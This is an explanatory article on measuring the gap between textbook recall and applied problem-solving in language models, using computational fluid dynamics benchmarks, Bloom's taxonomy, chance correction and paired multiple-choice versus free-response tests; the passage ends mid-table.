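# Measuring the Gap Between Textbook Recall and Applied Problem-Solving in Language Models on Science and Engineering

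## What recall and application mean, and how each is scored

Language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, often answer questions about a science far better than they solve problems in it. *CFDLLMBench* (Somasekharan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) tested models released in 2024 and early 2025 on computational fluid dynamics (CFD), the calculation of how liquids and gases move. One model answered 92% of a set of lecture-note questions correctly, while the best score on writing simulation code was 14%. Those models are several generations old, so the 14% is a poor guide to what current ones can do. Better models alone would not settle how much of the gap comes from the models and how much from the two tests.

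### Stating a law and using it

Recall means producing or recognising a fact, definition or formula stated in teaching material. Application means using such knowledge to solve a problem whose solution is not in the material.

The distinction between recall and application is much older than language models. Its standard form is Bloom's taxonomy, which classifies what a course expects students to learn. Benjamin Bloom, an examiner at the University of Chicago, started it around 1949 so that universities could exchange exam questions that tested the same objectives. His group published it in 1956, and a second group revised it in 2001. Krathwohl, who worked on both versions, lists the six revised categories in *A Revision of Bloom's Taxonomy* (2002) as remember, understand, apply, analyse, evaluate and create. Remembering means retrieving relevant knowledge from long-term memory, and applying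 means carrying out or using a procedure in a given situation.

Recall and application each have subdivisions that matter for testing models. Within recall, Richard Mayer (2002), in *Rote Versus Meaningful Learning*, separates recognising (which of these four is a major export of Colombia?) from recalling (who wrote *The Charge of the Light Brigade*?). Within application, he separates executing, which is using a known procedure on a familiar exercise such as long division, from implementing, where the task is unfamiliar and the student must also understand the problem well enough to choose a procedure. He illustrates the broader difference between recall and application with Ohm's law, where writing down the formula tests whether a student has retained the lesson, and rearranging a circuit to get the most current through it tests whether the student can use it.

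Krathwohl warns against reading the six categories as a strict hierarchy in which application is always above recall and always harder, because explaining something can be more complex than executing a routine procedure. A question's format doesn't determine its category either. Bloom's original handbook illustrated every category, including the most complex, with examples that were largely multiple choice.

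A teacher who knows the syllabus can tell a familiar exercise from a new problem, but this is harder with models because most developers do not release their training data. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) complain about this in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* A problem that looks like application may therefore be one the model has seen many times in training.

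The best-known measurement of the gap between recall and application in people comes from physics teaching. *Force Concept Inventory* (Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer, 1992) introduced a multiple-choice test of the idea of force that needs no calculation. Its wrong options (distractors) come from everyday beliefs about motion. For example, many students answer that a lorry hitting a small car pushes harder than the car does, although by Newton's third law each pushes on the other equally hard. Physics professors tended to find the questions trivial until they saw their own students' scores. *Who needs Physics Education Research!?* (Hestenes, 1998) reported that in a typical university course nearly 80% of students could state the third law at the start, while fewer than 15% fully understood it at the end. Interviews with 16 graduate students showed the same pattern for buoyancy. Only two really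 understood it, and a third of the others could state Archimedes' principle without knowing that the upward force comes from a difference in pressure.

The physicist David Griffiths doubted that a multiple-choice test could support such a conclusion. He showed how one might construct a valid physical argument for every option in a question on combined forces, so that a good student could be misled. Hestenes replied that interviews had found nobody who understood the concepts and still missed the question, and that the real problem was too many students choosing the right option for the wrong reasons. Hestenes seems more convincing, since he had talked to the students, but his reply also suggests that a model's correct choice on a single question is weak evidence of correct reasoning. Hestenes and colleagues relied on the pattern of answers over the whole test, and regarded errors as more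 informative than correct answers.

The inventory therefore shows that people can state a law they cannot use, and that a multiple-choice test can expose this if its wrong answers are chosen carefully enough. It does not show that models fail in the same way. Students come to their first physics class with years of experience pushing and throwing things, and a model's mistakes have other origins.

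### One stability condition, three items

The difference is easier to see with one piece of knowledge carried through several kinds of item. A simple flow simulation divides space into cells of width Δx and time into steps of length Δt, and computes each new value from old values nearby. Suppose a fluid moving at speed u carries some quantity φ, say the concentration of a dye, from left to right. The simplest workable scheme is

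φᵢ(new) = φᵢ − C (φᵢ − φᵢ₋₁), with C = u Δt/Δx.

Collecting terms gives φᵢ(new) = (1 − C) φᵢ + C φᵢ₋₁. As long as C is between 0 and 1, each new value is a weighted average of two old ones, so the values stay bounded. If C exceeds 1, one weight becomes negative, small differences between neighbouring cells grow at every step, and the results soon become meaningless. The requirement C = u Δt/Δx ≤ 1 is the Courant–Friedrichs–Lewy (CFL) condition for this scheme. Physically, it means the fluid must not cross more than one cell in one time step.

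As a multiple-choice question, the item might offer four conditions for stability: u Δt/Δx ≤ 1, u Δx/Δt ≤ 1, Δt ≤ Δx²/u, and no limit at all. The test-taker only has to recognise the correct formula, and may not need to do even that. The second and third options have inconsistent units, so somebody who has never heard of the condition can eliminate them and guess between the other two.

In the calculation version, the test-taker gets u = 2 m/s and Δx = 0.01 m and must find the largest stable time step. This requires recalling the formula correctly, rearranging it, and dividing to get Δt ≤ 0.01/2 = 0.005 s. A guess would almost certainly be wrong. Still, this is executing in Mayer's sense, the kind of exercise that follows the formula in lecture notes.

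The programming version might read, "Simulate a pulse of dye carried along a pipe at 2 m/s and save its shape after 0.2 s." The test-taker has to notice that the stability condition applies, since the question doesn't mention it, and a program that ignores it can look correct. The online course Practical Numerical Methods with Python demonstrates this with a program that moves a wave at speed 1 across a domain of length 2, using a fixed time step of 0.025. The picture gets steadily sharper as the grid goes from 41 points (C = 0.5) to 61 (C = 0.75) and 71 (C = 0.875). With 85 points, C is 1.05 and the solution blows up, although the rest of the program is unchanged. Computing the time step from the grid spacing fixes this. The corrected program still takes 20 steps on every grid, so, as the course notes, a finer grid covers a shorter stretch of time. A program that must give the answer at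 a stated time also has to adjust the number of steps.

*Upwinding and stability*, a section of an online textbook on numerical computation, states that the CFL condition is necessary but not sufficient for convergence (getting closer to the true solution as the grid gets finer). If the fluid flows from right to left, the scheme above takes its information from the wrong side, and no choice of time step corrects this. Fixing the value at the outflow end of the pipe instead of the inflow end makes the solution blow up when the pulse arrives there. Replacing the difference φᵢ − φᵢ₋₁ with one centred on the cell looks like an improvement, but it makes the scheme unstable with these simple time steps, even inside the CFL limit.

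So the program passes only if the scheme, direction, boundary condition, time step and code are all correct. A model that remembers the formula, and answers the multiple-choice question and the calculation perfectly, could still get one of these wrong. It could also fail because it saved the wrong variable. A score of "fail" does not distinguish the two causes.

### Four ways of marking

A program scores multiple-choice questions by checking whether the model's letter or number is the right one. In the fluid dynamics test, the prompt told models to reply with a single number from 1 to 4. This scoring is easy and leaves no room for dispute unless a question is faulty. Balepur and colleagues object that picking an answer and producing one are separate skills, and that models are often inconsistent between the two. They also estimate that only about 7% of what people ask ChatGPT involves judging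 or comparing given answers, whereas 71% of the tasks in OpenAI's published evaluation of GPT-4 were multiple choice. They criticize multiple choice for a lack of depth, placing it at the basic levels of Bloom's taxonomy, but they count applying among those levels.

A free-response question shows no options, so the grader has to interpret the model's answer. A rule-based grader compares the answer with the reference by fixed rules, for instance by extracting a number and allowing a small tolerance. For the time-step calculation the reference is 0.005 s, and a model may reasonably write 5 ms, 5 × 10⁻³ s or 1/200 of a second. Rules that don't cover one of these forms will mark a correct answer wrong. A model grader, a second language model that judges whether the answer matches the reference, can handle this variety, but Balepur and colleagues caution that such judges are not always reliable.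 Longer answers are harder to mark, and *EAIRA* (Cappello, Madireddy and colleagues, 2025) lists slow analysis and subjective interpretation among the drawbacks. In 2026, expert audits examined how often marking goes wrong on well-known science tests.

Execution-based grading runs the model's output and compares the result with a trusted solution. Somasekharan and colleagues apply three checks to each simulation program. The program must run, its result at the final time must be close to the reference, and its error must fall when the graders refine the grid and the time step. A result counts as close if the sum of its squared errors is at most 10% of the sum of the squared reference values. This grading accepts any valid numerical method, which is an advantage over comparing the code with a reference program.

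Because the errors are squared, the 10% limit allows a typical error of about 32% of the solution's typical size (the square root of 0.1 is 0.316). Tightening the limit from 10% to 1% cut the best system's success rate from 33.6% to 26.4% on a separate set of tasks in the same benchmark, where a model prepares input files for the simulation package OpenFOAM.

Letter matching has one distortion that the other methods mostly escape, which is that a blind guess sometimes earns a mark. Chance correction removes it. Suppose a test-taker knows the answer to a fraction p of the questions and guesses evenly among k options on the rest. The expected score is s = p + (1 − p)/k, and solving for p gives

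p = (s − 1/k)/(1 − 1/k).

Correcting for blind guessing on four-option questions lowers a score of 92% to (0.92 − 0.25)/0.75, or about 89%. Guessing therefore accounts for about three of the 78 points between 92% and 14%. The correction is larger for low scores. The weakest model on the fluid dynamics questions drops from 60% to 47%.

The formula assumes that a test-taker either knows the answer or has no idea. Someone who can always rule out two options and guesses between the remaining two scores 50%, and the correction treats that person as knowing a third of the material. Options can also help by reminding a model of a formula or letting it work backwards. Researchers measure these effects with the option gain, which is accuracy with options shown minus the accuracy that free-response performance plus lucky guessing would predict. Balepur and colleagues recommend several other remedies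 for guessing that examiners already use, including negative marking that lets models abstain and asking for a confidence in each option.

### A short history of the tests

None of the tests described here still separates the leading models well. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (MMLU, 2020) introduced multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from the humanities to the hard sciences, with at least 100 questions in each. Untrained crowd workers scored 34.5%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The paper estimated expert accuracy at about 89.8%, using the 95th percentile of human scores on the source exams where available and educated guesses elsewhere.

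Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023) thought that existing tests of scientific problem-solving stayed too close to school subjects and elementary algebra. For *SciBench*, they collected college-level problems in mathematics, chemistry and physics that a model has to work out, and sorted the errors by ten problem-solving abilities. No prompting method clearly beat the others, and some prompts that improved one ability made another worse. In *GPQA*, David Rein and colleagues (2024) returned to multiple choice, with graduate-level questions they called "Google-proof", meaning that a web search should not be enough to answer them.

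Leading models outgrew these tests partly because the models got better. Reasoning models, which learn to write out long intermediate steps before answering, are good at multi-step problems with checkable answers, like those in SciBench. But the tests also became less reliable. Public questions end up in training data, some questions can be answered without knowing the subject, and a few MMLU questions have no correct answer, so the remaining "errors" near the top of the scale are less and less useful for judging the model. Balepur and colleagues discuss all of these problems, and the last two could have been caught with the item-writing rules that educators have used for decades.

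One response, set out by Cappello and colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory, is to test in layers. Multiple-choice questions test factual recall and open responses test problem-solving, followed by controlled trials on research tasks and then observation of scientists using models in their own work. This is a sensible way to assess models more broadly, but it ties each skill to a format, so a drop in score from one layer to the next could come from the change in skill or the change in format.

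### Why one percentage does not subtract from the other

The same problem affects the 92% and 14% scores. It is unclear what the 78-point gap between them measures, because the two tests differ in format and correcting for chance removes only the most obvious part of that difference.

The questions and the programming tasks also differ in difficulty, and nobody has put them on a common scale. A harder set of questions or an easier set of programs would have produced a smaller gap from the same models. Item response theory, used in educational testing, could provide a common scale by estimating the difficulty of each item and the ability of each test-taker together, but it needs the same test-takers to attempt both sets, and preferably more than a handful of them. Human performance could also provide a comparison. Somasekharan and colleagues think that the leading models match or beat a typical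 engineer without reference books on the questions, and that a trained graduate student would reliably solve the programming tasks. If so, the programs are easier than the questions for people but harder for models, which would be good evidence of a real difference in ability. This is plausible, but the researchers inferred it from what practitioners generally expect and tested no one.

A model can fail most long problems even if it is reliable on each step. If a solution has 24 steps and the model gets each one right 92% of the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole solution right 0.92²⁴ of the time, or about 14%. Real steps are not independent, and no one has counted the steps in these tasks, so the match with the reported score is a coincidence. But the example shows that a single level of reliability can produce two scores this far apart, with no separate weakness in application.

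Scoring also differs. A correct multiple-choice answer earns full marks whether the model derived it or reached it by elimination. A simulation succeeds only if it passes all three checks, so a program that runs and converges but misses the error limit by one point scores the same as one that never starts.

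## One subject tested at several levels

The scores of 92% and 14% come from CFDLLMBench, which Somasekharan and colleagues designed to test a single subject from lecture notes to working simulations. In this benchmark, CFDQuery has 90 multiple-choice questions, CFDCodeBench has 24 programming tasks, and FoamBench has 126 tasks in OpenFOAM, a free simulation package widely used at universities and companies. The design is appealing because a model that knows the theory but fails the simulations seems to have trouble specifically with application. In 2026 several groups ran newer models on the OpenFOAM tasks, and most got far higher scores.

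### What each part contains

Three specialists compiled CFDQuery from lecture notes, textbooks and web pages that they had checked. The questions cover fluid mechanics, linear algebra and numerical methods, and some need more than memory. Somasekharan and colleagues print one in full, about the drifting dye of the previous section, now with a centred difference in space and a third-order Runge–Kutta method in time (which evaluates the rate of change three times per step). The test-taker must pick the scheme's modified equation, the equation it effectively solves once its largest error is included.

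A Taylor expansion gives the answer. The centred difference (φᵢ₊₁ − φᵢ₋₁)/(2Δx) equals ∂φ/∂x + (Δx²/6) ∂³φ/∂x³ plus smaller terms, and the error from the time steps is only of order Δt³. The modified equation is therefore

∂φ/∂t + u ∂φ/∂x = −(u Δx²/6) ∂³φ/∂x³ + smaller terms.

The answer key seems to be wrong both in putting a plus sign before the Δx² term and in including a Δt² term, and none of the other three options is right either. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the keyed answer and were marked correct. GPT-4o and o3-mini were marked wrong for choosing an option that has the correct Δx² term and a different spurious term. One faulty question is little evidence about the other 89, although the team's experts had reviewed all 90 and picked this one as an example. CFDQuery is also not a pure test of recall, since a test-taker would normally derive this answer.

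Each CFDCodeBench task gives an equation, its boundary and initial conditions and the region to cover. The model must write a Python program that solves the equation and saves the solution at the final time. Seventeen tasks come from teaching material with published solutions, such as the online course CFD Python, and seven harder ones come from the examples of Dedalus, a research code for differential equations. The programs average 70 lines.

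Each program must then pass the three checks from the previous section. It must run (by default within 60 seconds), keep its normalised squared error within 10%, and get more accurate on a finer grid. The last check makes sense when the reference is an exact formula, but some references are programs written by experts, which have numerical errors of their own. A model's program can move further from such a reference as it gets closer to the true solution, so a good program could fail.

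The instructions may have caused some failures too. The example prompt for Burgers' equation, a simple model of how waves steepen, has the phrase "the relevant variables specified for the problem" where it should name the variable to save. The cause appears to be a mismatch between a field called "save values" in the task file and the name "save_values" in the program that assembles the prompts. Burgers' equation has only one unknown, so a model can guess which variable to save, but a flow problem with two velocities and a pressure leaves more room for error. If the models received prompts with this gap, some of their failures are due to the benchmark.

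In FoamBench, the model writes input files for an existing solver instead of writing a new solver. A typical OpenFOAM project has six or seven of these files, with 300 to 600 lines in total, in a fixed folder layout, and their entries have to agree with each other. The 110 basic tasks are ten variations on each of 11 tutorials that come with the software, and they change details such as the inlet speed or the viscosity. Experts wrote the 16 advanced tasks, which go beyond the tutorials. Some need a different turbulence model or a resized domain, and others need an obstacle of a new shape. An OpenFOAM run succeeds if it finishes and its error is at most 10%. This rule is more lenient than the one for code because it has no refinement check.

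The prompts for the basic tasks leave out most of the geometry. One describes supersonic flow over a step in a channel and gives the solver, the inlet speed and temperature, and the time step, but not the size of the channel or the step. Somasekharan and colleagues left these out because they expected an agent to look up the matching tutorial. A model that cannot look anything up would have to remember the tutorial's dimensions, so for that model the applied task is partly a test of recall.

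### Scores of the 2024 and early 2025 models

Somasekharan and colleagues tested five commercial models (Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Haiku 3.5, o3-mini, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and one small open model, Gemma-2-9B. On OpenFOAM, they tested each model both by having it write all the files in reply to a single prompt and by running it inside an agent, a program that lets a model use tools, see the results and try again. The better of their two agents, Foam-Agent, retrieves files from similar tutorials, writes the new case and runs it, and then a "reviewer" step uses the error messages to correct the files.

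| Test | Items | Help | Best success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFDQuery | 90 | none | 92% | 85–96% |
| CFDCodeBench | 24 | none | 14% | 4–31% |
| FoamBench basic | 110 | none | 4.5% | 2–10% |
| FoamBench basic | 110 | agent | 34% | 25–43% |
| FoamBench advanced | 16 | none | 0.7% | 0–19% |
| FoamBench advanced | 16 | agent | 25% | 10–50% |

The intervals treat the items as independent draws from a larger pool and use the nearest whole number of successes. They are too narrow for the basic tasks because those tasks are variations on only 11 cases. A score of 0.7% on 16 tasks is about a ninth of a task, so it only makes sense as an average over repeated attempts.

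Gemma-2-9B scored lowest on the questions, at 60%, and solved no OpenFOAM task under any set-up. The ranking of the other models changed from test to test. The reasoning model o3-mini did best on the questions, while Sonnet 3.5 did best on the basic OpenFOAM tasks. An average run on those tasks cost $6.56 with Sonnet 3.5 and $0.42 with GPT-4o.

In the best basic set-up, Foam-Agent with Sonnet 3.5, 84% of the cases (92) ran to the end but only 34% (37) were physically right, so half of all the tasks ended in a finished simulation with the wrong numbers. This is the most worrying result in the study, since a user who checked only that the program had finished would have accepted all 92. On the programming tasks, too, most of the commercial models wrote code that ran in over 60% of cases, but far less of it was accurate.

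Somasekharan and colleagues switched off the agent's parts one at a time to see what each contributed. Sonnet's success rate on the basic tasks fell from 34% to 20% without the reviewer and to 25% without retrieval. On the advanced tasks, removing either part reduced the number solved from four to two. Retrieved tutorials mostly prevented missing files and undefined keywords, while the reviewer mostly caught entries that contradicted each other.

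Retrieval helped weaker models much more. Without it, o3-mini fell from 26% to 0.9% on the basic tasks, and Haiku 3.5 fell from 19% to 0.9%. Apparently these models failed because they did not know OpenFOAM's file conventions well enough to write a case from memory, not because they could not apply what they knew. In the other agent, MetaOpenFOAM, retrieval made little difference for Sonnet (13.6% with it and 14.5% without).

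One advanced task is to simulate flow past two square obstacles. The prompt gives their sizes and positions, but Foam-Agent with Sonnet 3.5 built the wrong geometry and therefore the wrong mesh (the division of the space into cells). Somasekharan and colleagues attribute this to poor spatial reasoning.

### Whether the gap shows a failure of application

The design does not quite support the conclusion that these models knew fluid dynamics but could not use it, mainly because the three tests share no items. Showing that a model failed to apply the CFL condition, for instance, would require evidence that it knew the condition, but no question in CFDQuery is paired with a programming task. The best model missed about seven of the 90 questions, and those seven could concern the methods that the programs need.

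The small number of tasks is less of a problem for the main gap than for comparisons among code, basic OpenFOAM and advanced OpenFOAM. Even the top of the interval for code, 31%, is far below 92%. But the intervals for the three overlap, so the results don't show which is hardest.

Somasekharan and colleagues describe the tests as three progressively challenging tiers, but the best scores drop from 92% to 14% and then rise to 34%. They probably rise because only OpenFOAM had agent help. For the programming tasks, the models wrote one program without seeing it run, which is an unusual way to write simulation code. With a single prompt throughout, the scores fall steadily, from 92% to 14%, 4.5% and 0.7%. It is unknown what the models would have scored on the programming tasks if they had been able to run and fix their code. The scores are also harder to compare because the success rules differ,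 and the code has to pass a refinement check that the OpenFOAM cases skip.

Models have probably seen many of the tutorials behind the 17 simpler programming tasks and the 110 basic OpenFOAM tasks. That familiarity should have raised their scores, so it cannot explain why they were low, but it becomes more of a concern as scores rise.

### The same OpenFOAM tasks in 2026

In January 2026, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues reported results on the advanced tasks for FlamePilot, an agent that searches the tutorial folders and runs ordinary command-line tools (*Towards LLM-enabled autonomous combustion research*). All 16 cases ran, compared with ten for Foam-Agent, and seven succeeded (44%). The researchers then inspected the results by hand and judged the flows physically plausible. They argue that a point-by-point comparison penalizes small differences in the mesh, the boundaries or the stopping point,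 and that some of FlamePilot's meshes were better than the reference ones.

They were judging their own system, but the objection is sound, as a simple case shows. If the reference is a sine wave and the model's result is the same wave shifted by an angle δ, the normalised error over a full cycle is 2(1 − cos δ). This reaches 10% at δ ≈ 18°, a twentieth of a cycle. A simulation could therefore reproduce an oscillating wake correctly in every other respect and still fail because the oscillation started slightly late. A steady background flow would make the limit easier to meet, since it adds to the denominator but not to the error.

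The same group examined meshing more closely in February, in *A Preliminary Assessment of Coding Agents for CFD Workflows* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They used OpenCode, a general coding agent with no built-in knowledge of fluid dynamics, and divided the 16 advanced tasks into nine that are close to a tutorial and seven with flow past an obstacle. With the agent's standard instructions, the model MiniMax M2.1 completed four of the nine tasks close to a tutorial. It completed all nine, seven of them with an error below 10%, when instructed to find the closest tutorial, copy it, change as little as possible and use the error logs for repairs. Good instructions were enough on these tasks because the tutorial was already nearly right.

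Obstacles were harder for MiniMax M2.1. Xiao and colleagues tested it on four of the seven cases, and in two of them the mesh it built had no obstacle. In a third, it copied a tutorial mesh and left the cylinder in the tutorial's position. The fourth worked, but the model used a more elaborate meshing tool than the task needed. GPT-5.2 built meshes for all four cases and ran the simulations to completion, including the two with square obstacles, where Foam-Agent had failed.

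In the February version of the task, the two squares have sides of 1 unit and the channel is 5 units long and 2.5 high. OpenFOAM's meshing tool, blockMesh, needs a list of rectangular blocks, each defined by its corner numbers. Extending the sides of both squares across the channel cuts it into five columns and three rows, or 15 blocks. Two of these are the solid squares, so the model has to list the other 13, with 48 corners (24 at the front and 24 at the back), and mark the squares' sides as walls. No single step is difficult, but one wrong corner number spoils the shape, so careful bookkeeping seems to matter at least as much as spatial imagination.

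Xiao and colleagues slightly reworded the four prompts and report no error scores, only that the runs finished and the flow patterns looked reasonable. That is enough to tell whether a model can mesh two squares, but not whether GPT-5.2 would have passed the 10% test.

By September, the best general coding agents could solve nearly all the basic tasks. In *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?*, Shi and Zhang (2026) ran the 110 cases once with each of four models, each in an off-the-shelf agent. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 96.4%, GPT-5.5 92.5%, DeepSeek V4 89.3% and Qwen3.5-Plus 77.2%. These rates are far above the 34% of a year earlier, but the new agents also had help, because they had to read the relevant tutorial before writing anything. Opus 4.6 solved 92.7% when it could choose whether to open tutorials and 80.9% when none were available.

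Being able to fix errors also helped. An OpenFOAM case usually needs one command to build the mesh and another to solve the equations. Opus 4.6 solved 71.8% of the cases with two commands, 90.0% with up to five and 96.4% with up to ten. Telling it to reflect before running the solver made no difference. So a current model could write most of these cases correctly on the first attempt, and most of the rest after reading an error message.

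Shi and Zhang's comparison of their result with Foam-Agent's 88.2% is misleading. They counted a case as solved only if its error was below the benchmark's threshold, whereas the 88.2% is the share of cases that ran, as *Does a completed simulation run mean a usable urban wind result* (2026) makes clear. On these tasks, Shi and Zhang saw gaps of about 20 points between a judgement that a case had run properly and a numerical check of the flow. The new agents' lead over the specialised one is probably larger than it looks.

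In November, *EasyFoam* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported a much lower score. It reran all 126 tasks with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and replaced the single error limit with three groups of checks. The first requires the whole workflow to finish. The second requires the numbers to be sound, and covers problems such as poor mesh quality, impossible values and time steps that are too long. The third requires the quantities the task is about to agree with the reference. For a square cavity with a moving lid, for example, the result must include a return flow of roughly the right speed, and the velocity profiles may differ from the reference by at most 8% on average and 20% at any point. Missing evidence counts as failure.

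| System, all with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Ran to the end | Passed all checks |
|---|---|---|
| EasyFoam | 97.6% | 41.3% |
| ChatCFD | 34.9% | 16.7% |
| MetaOpenFOAM 2.0 | 28.6% | 4.8% |
| Foam-Agent | 59.5% | 4.0% |

Foam-Agent completed far more runs than ChatCFD, but the checks accepted far fewer of its runs. Doubling all the tolerances raised EasyFoam's total only from 52 tasks to 62, so the result does not depend much on the exact tolerances Yin and colleagues chose. They also ran controls on ExtFoamBench, a harder set of their own. The checks accepted all 30 runs that should pass, including exact repeats, and rejected all ten in which the researchers had deliberately changed the physics, for instance by reversing gravity.

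Even so, some of the strictness is about following instructions. One simulation of flow through a bend stopped after 145 iterations because a rule copied from the tutorial ended it once the solution had settled. The task specified 500 iterations, so the run failed, although an engineer might well have accepted it. In a shallow-water case, the agent's own check missed a finished run because the solver had indented some lines of its log.

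The 41% and 96% results are hard to reconcile. The two studies differ in model, agent, software version and marking, and Yin and colleagues include the 16 advanced tasks. DeepSeek V4, which is related to the model in the November study, scored 89.3% under the September rules, which suggests that marking explains much of the difference. Applying both sets of checks to the same simulations would test this directly.

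Yin and colleagues also object that the basic tasks mostly change numbers within a fixed tutorial case, and that the advanced tasks are few and differ mainly in turbulence model and geometry. ExtFoamBench has 100 tasks in ten families, including stirred tanks, collapsing bubbles and the air flow around a car. EasyFoam completed 72 of them and passed six, and the other three systems passed none. In 56 cases, EasyFoam's simulation was numerically sound but the result was wrong. In 51 of these, it extracted the required quantities, but at least one did not match the reference. So getting from a working simulation to the right answer is still difficult for an agent with a cheap model. No one has yet reported how the strongest models do on these tasks.

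Both autumn studies suggest that missing knowledge is one cause of failure. Tutorials raised Opus 4.6's score by 15.5 points. On a subset of 63 FoamBench tasks, EasyFoam's repair procedure and its written guidance on setting up and checking a case raised acceptance from 36.5% to 55.6%. Both gains came without retraining the model. If weak reasoning had caused all the failures, the added material should not have helped this much.

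### Sorting existing questions by mental operation

Writing new tasks at several levels takes specialists a long time. *STEMVerse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead sorts 20,374 questions from existing tests, including MMLU, GPQA and SciBench. GPT-4o labelled each question with its field within mathematics, physics, chemistry or biology, and with one of the six categories of Bloom's taxonomy. Postgraduate students in the four subjects checked a random tenth of the labels, with agreement scores between 0.87 and 0.92.

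The researchers then tested 16 open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards. The pattern across categories is more interesting than the level. These are the scores of Qwen3-14B-Instruct, one of the two largest and newest models in the study:

| Category | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remember | 79% | 53% | 49% | 42% |
| Understand | 0% | 83% | 92% | 72% |
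| Apply | 64% | 26% | 27% | 32% |
| Analyse | 39% | 39% | 37% | 61% |
| Evaluate | 60% | 56% | 60% | 72% |
| Create | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Accuracy does not fall steadily from Remember to Create. The more extreme scores probably come from tiny groups of questions. In biology, every model scored either 0% or 100% on Create, which would fit a group of one question, and all the chemistry scores for Understand are multiples of one thirteenth, which would fit a group of 13. The Remember and Apply groups are much larger, and the model scored 10 to 27 points higher on Remember in all four subjects. This gap between recall and application, measured within one broad format, is far smaller than the 78-point gap in fluid dynamics.

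This is still not a clean measurement, because each category mixes school questions with graduate ones. A low score for Apply could mean that the questions with that label come from harder tests. This may be a problem in mathematics, where the questions range from primary-school word problems to olympiad problems. The label also describes what a student would have to do, but a model may remember the worked solution from training.

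The sorting does show, with little effort, where a model is weak, and it can distinguish two models with the same overall score. Li and colleagues also hope to use it to separate failures of knowledge from failures of reasoning, but their own examples show how difficult that is. One question asks for the number of ways in which a C₆₀ molecule can vibrate. A molecule of N atoms has 3N independent motions, of which six move or rotate the whole molecule, so the answer is 3 × 60 − 6 = 174. A small Llama model answered 180. It may never have learned to subtract the six, or it may have known the rule and not used it. The label fits either explanation.

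Another example is a question about which fundamental force a pure gauge theory (a theory built on a certain kind of symmetry) can never describe well. The answer key gives the weak nuclear force. Qwen3-14B-Base wrote that such theories describe the electromagnetic, strong and weak forces but not gravity, and chose gravity. That choice follows directly from what the model had written, so if it is wrong, the mistake is in the physics the model started from. This would make it a failure of knowledge on a question labelled Analyse, although Li and colleagues present it as a breakdown in reasoning, with an answer that contradicts the preceding evidence.

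## The same questions with and without answer options

A paired design can show how much the answer options contribute to a high score. Researchers ask a model the same questions with and without the options and compare its accuracy. Both versions require the same knowledge, so a difference should come from the options or the marking.

### A test written by power engineers

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit that does research for the electricity industry, made a comparison of this kind in 2025. According to the American Public Power Association, 94 power-sector experts wrote more than 2,100 questions with answers on 35 topics, partly from EPRI's own reports. The models first answered multiple-choice questions from memory, then answered the same questions with web search. Finally, they wrote short answers in their own words to a set of open-ended versions.

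EPRI's *Open Power AI Consortium Member Representative Committee Meeting* (2025), a November slide deck, reports results for four models that were among the strongest at the time. Each score is the median of three runs, and a hard question counts three times as much as an easy one.

| Model | Options, from memory | Options, web search | No options, web search | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87% | 88% | 67% | 21 |
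| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 88% | 64% | 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 88% | 63% | 25 |
| Grok 4 | 88% | 88% | 52% | 36 |

With web search, the models' average accuracy fell from 88% with answer options to 61.5% without them. This is a drop of 26.5 points, which Raphael, the institute's chief AI officer, gives as about 27. All four models scored 88% with both search and options, but when the options were removed their scores differed by up to 15 points, and Grok 4, the best from memory, came last.

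EPRI rewrote only a subset of the questions in open-ended form, according to the fuller description in EPRI Journal's *Winter 2026* (2026), although Raphael writes that it asked the same questions. The two scores are therefore not cleanly paired. Neither the slides nor the journal gives the subset's size, the rule for choosing it, or its multiple-choice score. If the subset was harder than the rest, the drop overstates the effect of removing the options.

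Difficulty does not seem to be the main cause. The slides also give multiple-choice scores of 85 to 86% for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, apparently without the extra weight for hard questions. With the weights, they score 87 to 88%. So the questions that experts rated hard seem to have been no harder for these models than the others when options were given, and a subset with many hard questions would not have had a much lower multiple-choice score.

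EPRI marked the answers automatically with Inspect, an open-source testing program from the UK AI Security Institute, and kept expert review as an option for high-stakes or borderline cases.

EPRI's *The Power Sector's AI Benchmarking Hub* is a website that the institute updates with new models as it tests them. Its written findings still include the result that models generally do better on multiple choice than on short answers, but they don't include a current figure for the gap. The 27-point gap was measured on models from 2025.

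### How much of the drop is guessing

The option gain E separates guessing from everything else that options do. By the same reasoning as in chance correction, a model that solves a fraction A_FT of the questions without options should score A_FT + (1 − A_FT)/k when it sees k options. Subtracting this from A_MC, its actual accuracy with options, gives

E = A_MC − A_FT − (1 − A_FT)/k

Collecting the terms in A_FT gives the form that Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, use:

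E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT (k − 1)/k

They call this quantity exploitation.

EPRI does not state in its slides or articles how many options its questions had. If there were four, EPRI's averages give an expected accuracy of 0.615 + 0.385/4 = 0.711, and E is 0.88 − 0.711, or about 17 points. Guessing would then explain roughly 10 of the 26.5 points. E would be about 14 points with three options and about 19 with five, so the conclusion does not depend much on the number of options. The gain varies more between models, from 13 points for GPT-5 to 24 for Grok 4.

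Without options, the models missed 38.5% of the questions. Adding options recovered 26.5 of those 38.5 percentage points, or about 69%. Guessing at random among four options would recover 25%, and guessing after always ruling out two wrong options would recover 50%.

E would also be inflated if the grader rejected correct free answers. For E to be zero, the models' true open-ended accuracy would have to be 84% (88% corrected for chance), which means the grader would have rejected more than a quarter of all correct answers. Marking errors could easily explain a few points, but probably not the whole gain.

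### Twenty-seven models on fifteen benchmarks

EPRI tested a few models on one subject. Raman and colleagues tested 27 models, from small open ones to OpenAI's o3, on 15 benchmarks, including MMLU, the hardest part of GPQA, and school and competition mathematics. They presented the questions in five ways.

| What the model gets | What it shows |
|---|---|
| The question alone | Unaided ability |
| The question and options together | Ordinary multiple choice |
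| The options alone | Cues in the options |
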